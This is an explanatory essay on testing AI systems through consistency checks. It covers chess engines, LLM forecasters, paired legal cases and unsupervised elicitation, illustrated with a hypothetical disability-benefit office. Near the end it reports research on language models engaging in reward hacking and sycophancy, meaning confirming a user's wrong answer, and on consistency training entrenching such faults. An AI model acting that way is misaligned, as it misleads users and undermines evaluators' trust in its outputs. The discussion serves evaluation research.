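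Let *f* be the system and *P* a relation among the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The tester needs a second relation, *Q*, that must hold among the true answers whenever *P* holds among the inputs. The system is consistent if *Q* also holds among *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂) and so on. One counterexample proves an error, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong. Fluri and his colleagues mostly used relations that have no exceptions. Every violation of such a relation is a real mistake, but they may have missed mistakes that a looser rule would have caught.

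"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" starts with chess, where programs play better than any person and nobody can reliably grade a program's individual judgments. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). Some pairs of positions should have the same rating. If White and Black swap set-ups and the turn passes to the other colour, the rating should stay the same. It should also stay the same when the board is rotated, provided there are no pawns and nobody can castle, because only pawn moves and castling depend on direction.

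Most of the program's ratings agreed closely. When the researchers swapped the two sides, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in about 0.01% of 400,000 positions from a game database. When they rotated or reflected the board, it changed by that much in 0.6%, or about 1,200, of 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns. A few errors were severe. In one position from a master-level game, the program put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made that move.

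Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also found up to nine times as many failures when they bred positions for inconsistency instead of drawing them at random. A targeted search like this works well for finding bugs, but the benefit office needs a random sample to estimate how often ordinary claimants will run into them. The sample also has to be large. If the office draws 300 pairs of files at random and finds no failure, the true rate could still be about 1%.

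The language models of 2023 had more obvious faults. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast that some sporting records would get worse from year to year, which is impossible. When GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. An evaluator can recognize this as an error without knowing who deserves bail.

### Checking probabilities

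*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a procedure for checking probabilities. The tester starts with a question, such as whether the warehouse worker will be off work for at least 12 months. A language model writes related questions, and another call to a language model rejects any set in which the intended relation does not hold. The tester then asks the system each question separately, so that the system cannot adjust one answer to fit another, and scores how badly the answers break the rule.

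Evaluators need to check how two questions are related, because everyday wording can make them look like opposites when the answer to both could be no. For example, if a warehouse worker on leave takes a desk job in the autumn, the answer is no to both "Will she be off work for 12 months?" and "Will she return to the warehouse within 12 months?" A system's probabilities for the two could therefore reasonably add up to 90%, with the other 10% covering cases like this.

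Combining unrelated questions also produces odd ones, such as how likely SpaceX is to reach some valuation given a good rice harvest in Sri Lanka. To avoid these, Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate the relevance of 2,000 combinations and kept the best 200 for each rule. The table applies three of their ten rules to the warehouse worker.

| Rule | Questions | What must hold | Answers that break it |
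|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Off work for at least 12 months; back at any work sooner | The two add up to 100% | 10% and 80% |
| Consequence | Off for at least 12 months; off for at least 6 | The first is no higher than the second | 30% and 20% |
| Conditional probability | Off for at least 6 months; off for at least 12 if she is off for 6; off for at least 12 | The first times the second equals the third | 40%, 50% and 10% |

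In the last row, 40% times 50% is 20%, so the system has given two different chances of a long illness, one stated directly and one implied by its answers about the six-month mark. It helps to test several rules. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who answers 50% to everything passes the negation rule, but that person fails the conditional rule because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

### Measuring a violation

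One way to measure the severity of a violation is by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose the system gives a 0.5 chance that the claimant will be off work for 12 months and a 0.6 chance that she will return sooner. Suppose it will also buy or sell tickets on these events for 50 and 60 cents, each paying $1 if its event happens. A bettor who sells the system one of each collects $1.10. Exactly one of the events will happen, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) draws on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

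If the prices never moved, she could repeat the trade and profit without limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which her trades change the prices. Moving an event's price from *a* to *b* earns her ln(*b*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative result is a loss. The *arbitrage score* is the largest profit she can guarantee. When the system gives probability *p* to a statement and *q* to its negation, the score is

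*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, this is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.010. The bettor earns this amount whatever happens by moving the prices to roughly 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1. If the claimant is off work for the year, the bettor loses about 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If the claimant returns sooner, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

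For answers of 0.89 and 0.01, the score is −2 ln(√0.8811 + √0.0011), or about 0.057. Both pairs have totals that differ from 1 by 0.10, but the second scores more than five times as high because the system's two answers put the claimant's chance of an early return at 11% and 1%, an elevenfold difference. In the first pair, the corresponding chances are 50% and 60%.

A higher score does not always mean a more harmful inconsistency. Suppose the office grants the benefit whenever the chance of a long illness is at least 50%. In the first pair, it would grant the benefit based on the direct answer of 50% but refuse it based on the 40% implied by the other answer. In the second pair, it would grant the benefit at both 89% and 99%. The logarithmic score suits an office that cares about rare disasters, but an office with a cut-off in the middle should also count how often two answers fall on opposite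 sides of it.

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and cap the bettor's total stake at one unit. Both pairs score 0.05 under their measure, because the bettor stakes half a unit on each question and makes 10% on it. Their figures are therefore on a different scale from the arbitrage scores.

The conditional rule has a similar formula. If *a* is the chance of the first event, *b* is the chance of the second given the first, and *c* is the chance of both, the arbitrage score is −2 ln(√(*abc*) + √((1 − *ab*)(1 − *c*))). The answers of 40%, 50% and 10% in the table score about 0.020.

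Small violations are normal, since an election model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues count a failure only when the violation score reaches 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The threshold is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 1% and 95% score about 0.016, though their total is only four points short of 100%.

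### What the checks have found

By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of negation pairs built from questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and on 52% of those built from news articles. It failed the conditional rule 41% and 66% of the time, respectively, and the consequence rule 27% and 18%. The consequence figures are less reassuring than they look, because two numbers picked at random have an even chance of being in the right order but will hardly ever add up to 1, as the negation rule requires.

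Training a model to forecast can make it more consistent overall but less consistent on some rules. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the same checks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after such training. Violations fell by 15% overall, and the average violation score on the consequence rule dropped from 0.010 to 0.003. But the average on the negation rule, the simplest one, rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

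Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns, divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, and asked for the probabilities of 14 events made from those ranges, each in a separate session. In one especially bad set of answers, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the range covering both 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Someone betting a third of a unit on each of these three answers could guarantee a profit of 0.011 units.

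The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, though they differed much less in accuracy. When the researchers varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, its answers became less consistent if the person asking mentioned that she'd had coffee that morning or that her phone battery was at 70%. A note giving her uninformed gut feeling that the probability was about 70% was among those that reduced consistency most. Benefit files are full of remarks that have no bearing on the decision, so the office should test whether such remarks make its system's answers less consistent. The experiment covers only share prices, and the tests of different prompts used only one model.

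When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. The office could therefore have the system estimate the chances of recovery at six, nine and twelve months together. A tester should still ask the questions separately, because the system will meet related questions in separate files. The one-query result may also help to explain a more favourable finding in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most models did very well on two checks: whether an outcome that implies another ever received the higher probability, and whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes were consistent with each other. Both checks compared outcomes of the same event, and a model may find it easier to take the links between those into account.

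These tests can all be run before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a share's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and found average guaranteed profits of between 0.007 and 0.008. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by the end of 2028. For a policy forecast about 2060, a consistency check may be the only numerical test that anyone now working on the policy will see.

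When a check fails, someone has to decide which answer to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 0.40 and her chance of winning by at least 5% at 0.50. Either lowering the second figure to 0.40 or raising the first to 0.50 would restore consistency. The paper argues for going back to the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate. If the benefit system's answers about six and twelve months conflict, the clerk should likewise compare the two explanations, since one may be based on a test result that the other leaves out.

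### Checking decisions

A draft that only grants or refuses an appeal has no probabilities to add up, so the tester can submit two versions of the case that differ in one fact. The decision should stay the same if the fact is irrelevant. A relevant fact should change the decision, or at least move it towards the side the fact favours.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The subjects decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Combining these variables produced four versions of the appeal, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each variable separately.

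Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, but professional judges had been influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that a language model drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, the two researchers tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

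In a later study, *Silicon Formalism*, the same two researchers compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case, described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger was hurt in an accident while getting a lift from a friend, and the court had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule (such as using the law of the place where the accident occurred) or a standard (such as using the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute). GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges' decisions were inconsistent and sometimes contained factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

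Posner and Saran doubt that the models are better judges. Experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students are, and GPT-4o behaved like the students. On this view, a judge who departs from a rule may have noticed that following it would be unjust, and noticing this is part of being good at the job. A perfect score is also weak evidence of good judging where the law is a standard. Standards leave room for discretion, so a judge who departs from the textbook answer may be using that discretion rather than making a mistake.

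Still, a defendant whose judge happens to dislike him has a fair complaint, and the experiment cannot distinguish wise mercy from favouritism. It also covers only one appeal, which is little evidence about judging in general.

The dispute also shows how paired legal cases differ from the chess tests. The rules of chess guarantee that a turned board is worth the same to both players, but nothing comparable guarantees that sympathy should have no effect on an appeal. A tester who calls such an effect an error is making a judgment about what good judging is. The benefit office should therefore list in advance the facts that may affect a decision, and have someone with the authority to interpret the benefit rule approve the list. Otherwise it may choose whichever interpretation makes the system look good.

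### Two pairs for the benefit system

The first pair changes the regional office code, which should not affect the decision. The tester should use the file of the neighbour with the permanent injury, because the warehouse worker's medical evidence could lead to a refusal under any code. If the system refuses the neighbour under one code and grants him the benefit under another, at least one of the decisions is wrong.

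Other parts of the file may also reveal the region. If the hospital's letterhead names the town, the system could still use the town's name to follow the office's old habits after the tester changes the code. In a second copy of the file, the tester should also change the letterhead and address but keep every medical fact the same.

The second pair changes a fact that should matter. In the altered file, the warehouse worker stopped work the previous June instead of in February, but her operation and recovery are the same. By May she has been off work for 11 months, so she would have to return within about a month for her absence to fall short of 12 months. The estimated chance of a long absence should rise well above 10%, and the refusal should probably become an award.

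The tester can tell which way this change should move the answer without a medical opinion. If the claimant recovers on the same day in both versions, an earlier start can only lengthen her time off work. The tester has to change the date everywhere it appears, including the employer's letter, or the file will contradict itself. The tester can leave the hospital's figure in as a trap. Nine in ten patients who reach this stage about three months after falling ill return to work within a year of falling ill, but that is weak evidence about someone who took 11 months to reach it. A system that repeats the figure in the altered case has not taken the new date into account.

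The office needs both pairs because a system that refused everyone would pass the first and fail the second. A system that reacted to every change in a file might pass the second but would probably fail the first.

### Telling inconsistency from chance

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same file can lead to an award on one run and a refusal on another. If the system grants a particular appeal on 90% of runs, two runs on the same file will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A single pair of conflicting decisions is therefore weak evidence that the altered fact caused the difference.

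The remedy is to measure how often the system gives different results for identical input. Suppose the office takes 200 files from the harsh office's region, runs each one twice, and then runs a copy with a different office code. The two runs of the original give different results for 12 files, or 6%. The first run and the altered copy give different results for 30, or 15%. The code therefore seems to account for about nine of the 15 percentage points.

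The direction of the disagreements is also evidence. Random changes should favour each version about equally often, so if 26 of the 30 disagreements favour the copy with the new code, chance is a poor explanation. Chance would produce 26 or more in that copy's favour only about once in 34,000 tries.

Probabilities need the same treatment. Suppose each of the system's answers typically varies by three percentage points from run to run. The sum of two answers then typically varies by about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so if the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 104%, chance could easily explain the excess. If the tester asks each question five times and averages the answers, the typical variation in the sum falls to about 1.9 points. An average sum of 110% would then be hard to attribute to chance.

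Some systems run without randomness, so repeated runs on the same input always agree. Even then, a difference in decisions between two versions of an input may not be meaningful, because a trivial change in wording can change a close decision. The tester can get a baseline for such a system by making clearly irrelevant changes, like a new file number or a different order of paragraphs, and counting how often the decision changes.

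Random variation between runs explained little of the inconsistency in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs made it only slightly more consistent. Conflicts that do arise by chance are still a problem, because a claimant should not win or lose by the luck of a single run. Fluri and colleagues suggest averaging several outputs to reduce such conflicts, but they would not trust a model with high-stakes decisions if it often contradicted itself through randomness alone.

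## Whether consistency is evidence of correctness

Suppose again that the benefit office reruns 200 files under a different office code and 30 of the decisions change. The code is irrelevant and the only possible decisions are an award and a refusal, so each of those 30 pairs contains one wrong decision, whatever made the two runs differ. At least 30 of the 400 decisions, or 7.5%, are therefore wrong. In the other 170 pairs the two decisions agree, but both may be wrong. If all of them were wrong, the error rate would be 92.5%, so the check puts almost no upper limit on the error rate.

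Correcting an inconsistency may guarantee only a very small improvement. If the system gives the warehouse worker a 50% chance of a long absence and a 60% chance of an earlier return, anyone can improve the pair of answers without knowing any medicine. Changing them to 45% and 55% reduces the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if she stays ill, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if she recovers. The inconsistency proves that there is an error, but it guarantees an improvement of only 0.005. Answers of 10% and 90% are consistent, yet their squared errors total 1.62 if she stays ill.

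Consistency tests can also be easy to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues used, including the paraphrase rule, which requires the same answer to a reworded question. Testing all ten would expose this forecaster. But an office that gave every disc patient the same table of average recovery times could satisfy every rule without helping anyone tell which patients will be ill for a year.

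People's judgments can also be consistent but only slightly more accurate than guessing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people to judge which of two blog posts was written by a man. The answers always followed the rule that if post A is more likely than post B to be by a man, post B cannot also be more likely than post A. They were right on 60% of the test pairs, where guessing would have scored 50%.

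### When agreement is evidence

Epistemologists have long asked how much more likely a story is to be true when several witnesses tell it. The answer depends on how reliable each witness is alone, and on whether they reached their stories independently.

Suppose the office thinks it equally likely that the claimant can and cannot work. Two doctors examine her separately, and each is right 70% of the time whichever is true. If both conclude that she cannot work, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. A third doctor who agrees raises it to 93%. But if the doctors decide by tossing coins, the probability stays at 50% however many agree, because agreement raises it only when each doctor is right more often than chance.

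Now suppose the doctors are right 70% of the time, but the second copies the first doctor's opinion in 80% of cases. The first doctor's opinion alone raises the probability to 70%, and the second doctor's agreement raises it only to 72%.

Running one model 25 times on the same file is more like asking one doctor 25 times than asking 25 doctors. Taking a majority vote makes the model's usual answer more likely to be the final one, even when it is wrong. If the model wrongly refuses a claimant on 40% of runs, the majority will be wrong only about 15% of the time, but if it wrongly refuses her on 60% of runs, the majority will be wrong about 85% of the time. The vote count is still useful, because a split of 13 to 12 is a sign that a person should look at the file. The office would need to test the model on cases whose answers it knows to find out whether files with 25 identical votes are decided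 correctly more often.

Agreement on an unlikely answer suggests that the answers have a common source, but that source may be wrong. If two clerks each predict that a claimant will return to work in the 38th week of the year, they are probably not guessing, since two people choosing among 52 weeks at random would match only one time in 52. But they may both have used the same out-of-date recovery chart. Two runs of one model always share the same training, which can lead both to the same error.

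### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency could still be a sign of correctness in practice, though not proof of it, because a forecaster with a good grasp of the world might avoid contradictions as a by-product. Paleka and colleagues looked for this connection using eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They measured how badly each forecaster broke each consistency rule and calculated its Brier score on resolved questions about events after the models' training data ended.

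The table gives some of the correlations between consistency, measured by the arbitrage score, and accuracy. Lower is better on both measures, so a correlation near 1 means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, while a negative correlation means that they tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
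| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditional probabilities in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule did well on both sets of questions, which makes it less likely that it came out near the top of ten rules by luck. A forecaster can pass the negation rule by answering 50% every time, but passing the conditional rule requires some idea of how one event bears on another. This cannot fully explain the conditional rule's success, because another of the ten rules also uses conditional probabilities and its correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. That rule requires the chance of an event to equal the average of its chances given each answer to a second question, weighted by how likely those answers are.

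There were few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for later models. With twelve unrelated forecasters, a measured correlation of −0.36 would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.8 and 0.3, and a measured 0.71 with one between about 0.2 and 0.9. The researchers excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, because including models that were bad at everything would have made the evidence for their hypothesis look stronger.

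Better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so part of the correlation may reflect general ability. For comparison, the models' Brier scores were also correlated with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for those from news articles. The conditional rule predicted accuracy much better than the exam did. The ten rules together were only slightly better than the exam, although their combined correlations rise to 0.85 and 0.66 when violations are scored by how far the answers are from what random sampling error would produce.

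Evidence from outside forecasting is less encouraging. A 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, cited by Paleka and colleagues, found little or no correlation between models' consistency across paraphrases and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. This is what one would expect if a model has learned a misconception thoroughly, because it will give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

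If the benefit office has to choose between two systems, the forecasting results are a modest reason to prefer the one that does better on conditional probabilities. They do not justify believing a particular draft, because the correlations compare forecasters with one another and do not directly show whether a forecaster's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. The questions also resolved within months, so the researchers' hope that the pattern extends to distant events is still a hypothesis.

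### Forcing the answers to agree

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a program to remove inconsistency from the forecasts of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Given a question, the program generates a related one, such as its negation, and asks the model both. It then treats the answers as betting prices and replaces them with the prices that would result if a bettor exploited the inconsistency. The program can apply the same correction to the corrected answers, and the researchers repeated this up to four times.

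One round of correction does not guarantee consistency. Suppose the model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer to about 55% by comparing it with the second, and corrects the second to about 65% by comparing it with the third. The two corrected answers still differ by about ten points.

Further rounds made the model more consistent on the rule the program enforced, most of all for negation. When the program enforced negation and paraphrase together, the model improved on both. But neither its consistency on the other rules nor the accuracy of its forecasts reliably improved. These were preliminary runs with one model and three of the ten rules, because each round multiplies the number of queries.

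The warehouse worker's forecasts help explain this. Moving them from 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% is certain to reduce the total squared error on the two questions, but it may increase the error on the one the office asked. If she stays ill, that error rises from 0.25 to about 0.30. The correction also adds no new information about her back, whereas a clerk who went back to the evidence might find some.

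### Searching a model for consistent answers

A more ambitious use of consistency is to find out what a model has learned when nobody can provide the right answers. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and the case against it.

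The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". She subtracts the average activations for each ending, so that the difference between the words themselves mostly disappears. She then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", the training minimises

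(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The left-hand term measures violations of the negation rule and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term penalizes the forecaster who always says 50%. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but incur a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 incur only 0.01. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things represented in a model would keep both terms small, and that knowledge of the truth would be one of them.

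Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both conditions perfectly. Suppose each question is whether a claimant qualifies. A probe could give "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1 whenever the file carries the harsh office's code, and the reverse for every other file. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the total penalty is zero. The probe gets the best possible score even though it detects only the office's code and nothing about anyone's health.

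The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers ran experiments. They used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. The method identified sentiment well on the original prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

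In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another model, trained to follow instructions, showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated herself emphatically. Benefit files often contain an earlier official's opinion that the claimant is fit for work, and a probe could likewise predict that opinion.

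Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that a standard statistical technique with no consistency rule, applied to the same pairs of texts, is about 97–98% as effective as the method. If that estimate is right, the method's early successes are weak evidence that consistency leads to truth.

Wen and colleagues use a richer standard in their method, *internal coherence maximization*. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable, meaning that the model can guess each label from all the others. For labels *y*ᵢ on examples *x*ᵢ, the score is

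*U* = *α* × Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to a label and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The search typically starts from eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the others make likeliest and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it, so that it does not get stuck early.

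After training on these labels, a Llama model judged solutions to maths problems correctly 77.0% of the time, against 78.1% after training on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Contrast-consistent search reached 67% and 63% on the same tasks. On the blog posts that people had judged with 60% accuracy, the new method reached about 80%.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of their success to mutual predictability rather than to the contradiction rule, which resembles an ordinary consistency check. Removing the rule made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. When the task was to choose the more helpful of two replies, however, the search without the rule gave every example the same label almost every time. The rule seems mainly to prevent empty solutions of this kind.

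They also designed a task on which the method should fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because agreement among labels could not reveal a preference that was not already part of the model's idea of a good poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit, proving that a model can improve itself by making its behaviour more coherent if the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that produced the data. The doctors had to meet a similar condition, since their agreement was evidence of correctness because each was already right more often than not.

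A pretrained model may have a decent idea of mathematical correctness but a poor one of what a benefit rule requires. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else stands out more than the truth. They did not test internal coherence maximization, but they did test contrast-consistent search and a relative of Wen's method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples guided by its own previous labels. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly reduced accuracy by less than five points, and changes of tense by less than two.

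The same researchers tried to label political statements by factual accuracy, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They also mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. Ideally, the methods would have produced confident labels for the maths and neutral ones for the politics, but confidence was similar on both. The benefit office could have the same problem, because its rule combines medical facts with a view of how much pain a person should work through. If a method labelled both with equal confidence, the office could not tell from the labels which part reasonable people disagree about.

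In these experiments the researchers had the right answers, so they could see the failures. Canavan and colleagues point out that the methods are most useful where nobody has the answers, and the same failures could go unnoticed there.

### Training a system to be consistent

Developers can also train a model directly to give consistent answers, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that they should do so more often. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, but some faults are visible only when answers are compared. For example, a model that praises an essay may be giving its honest assessment, but if it criticises the same essay when the user claims to dislike it, it is being sycophantic, or telling users what they want to hear. Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of related answers together and adding this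 score to the usual training objective. They argue that this is practical because recognising that two answers conflict is much easier than writing the right one.

The argument is strong for faults like the office code. The office knows that the code should not matter, even when it does not know who qualifies, and training on pairs of files could teach the system to ignore it. But if the system refuses the neighbour with the permanent injury under one code and grants him the benefit under another, refusing him under both would satisfy the training objective just as well as granting him the benefit under both.

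Africa and Mani (2026) tested this danger in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained models to have specific faults, applied seven kinds of consistency training, and measured whether each fault became more or less common. The training usually reduced reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and broad misbehaviour that had spread from training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. But it tended to increase sycophancy, which in this experiment meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

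Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training tends to remove faults that come and go when the prompt changes and to reinforce those that are stable. For methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, they prove that selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, and that choosing from more answers makes this worse. A benefit system that is most confident when it recognises the harsh office's code would therefore learn to follow the code more closely if the office trained it on the system's most confident answers. Africa and Mani also found that training on the model's own answers without selection accounted for much of the improvement in the less stable faults, so that improvement may not be due to the consistency requirement.

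Pres and colleagues acknowledge the finding about sycophancy and do not want models to be perfectly consistent. They warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to say anything useful, and they recommend combining consistency training with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers. Outside information is still necessary, as one of their examples shows. A model that claims to be right 70% of the time is consistent with its own behaviour only if it is right 70% of the time, and it cannot work that out without someone who knows the answers.

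Their proposal is therefore best suited to removing inconsistencies that people have already judged to be faults, and is much less promising as a replacement for correct answers. It also makes evaluation harder, because a check is weaker evidence once developers have used it in training. In the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, enforcing one rule improved the score on that rule without reliably improving anything else, so anyone who looked only at that score would have overestimated the forecaster. Evaluators should withhold some rules and some pairs of files from developers.

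### What to conclude from a pass or a fail

When a draft fails a check, the office can conclude that something is wrong, provided that the rule has no exceptions and chance variation does not explain the difference. It cannot conclude that the original decision is wrong. If changing the office code turns the neighbour's refusal into an award, a person should decide the case from the medical evidence, without assuming that either version is right. The office should also look for the same conflict in other files, because its cause may affect hundreds of claimants.

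How strongly a pass supports a decision's correctness depends on how often wrong decisions also pass. Suppose the office tests the system on past cases whose right answers it knows, and the system decides 80% of them correctly. Changing the code alters 5% of the right decisions and 20% of the wrong ones. If a new decision from the same system passes, meaning that it stays the same when the code is changed, the probability that it is right rises from 80% to about 83%. If the decision changes, the probability falls to 50%.

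A harder check would make a pass more informative. If half of the wrong decisions failed it, while still only 5% of the right ones did, a pass would raise the probability that a decision was right to about 88%. These figures would apply only to the system that the office tested. If developers then trained that system until every decision passed, a pass would no longer distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. The office would need new cases with known answers to find out whether the training had corrected the mistakes or only made them consistent.

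## Grading the stated reasons

Outcome tests and consistency checks need only the system's answers, but each draft also contains an argument, which an evaluator can grade immediately. Graders usually work from a *rubric*, a written list of scoring criteria. They should first check each cited fact and source, then whether each step follows, then whether the draft leaves out anything important, and only then score the whole. A grader who starts with an overall impression may let good prose persuade her before she checks the evidence.

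### A rubric for the benefit drafts

The rubric below has six items. The right-hand column applies them to the warehouse worker's refusal.

| Item | What the grader does | The refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | Find each stated fact in the file | Pass, if the file confirms her job, the operation and the surgeon's note |
| 2. Sources | Open each cited source and check that it supports the claim | Unknown until someone counts the hospital's past patients |
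| 3. Rule | Check that the draft applies the benefit rule correctly | Pass: a claimant must meet both conditions, so failing the 12-month one is enough |
| 4. Steps | Check that each conclusion follows, and list any unstated assumptions | Doubtful: the hospital's figure may not hold for people who lift things for a living |
| 5. Omissions | Compare the draft with a list of everything in the file that a decision should address | Fail, if the file contains a blood test that suggests an infection |
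| 6. Clarity | Decide whether the claimant could tell why she lost and what evidence might change the result | Partial: it gives the reason but does not mention what evidence would help her |

Omissions are hard to notice in a fluent draft, so someone should list the issues before reading it. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes a similar method for court cases. Graders receive a list of issues and mark whether a model's reasoning covers each one and reaches the right conclusion on it. A benefit clerk could write such a list from the claimant's file, including the blood test and any letter from her own doctor.

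The first five items measure soundness, which is whether the premises are true and support the conclusion. The sixth measures clarity, and the office should report it separately because a clear letter can still be wrong. No item rewards persuasiveness, which is useful in a sound draft but dangerous in an unsound one. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, also keeps its ten scores separate. They include scores for whether the result is correct, whether the answer identifies the issues, how well it applies the law to the facts, and its organisation and terminology.

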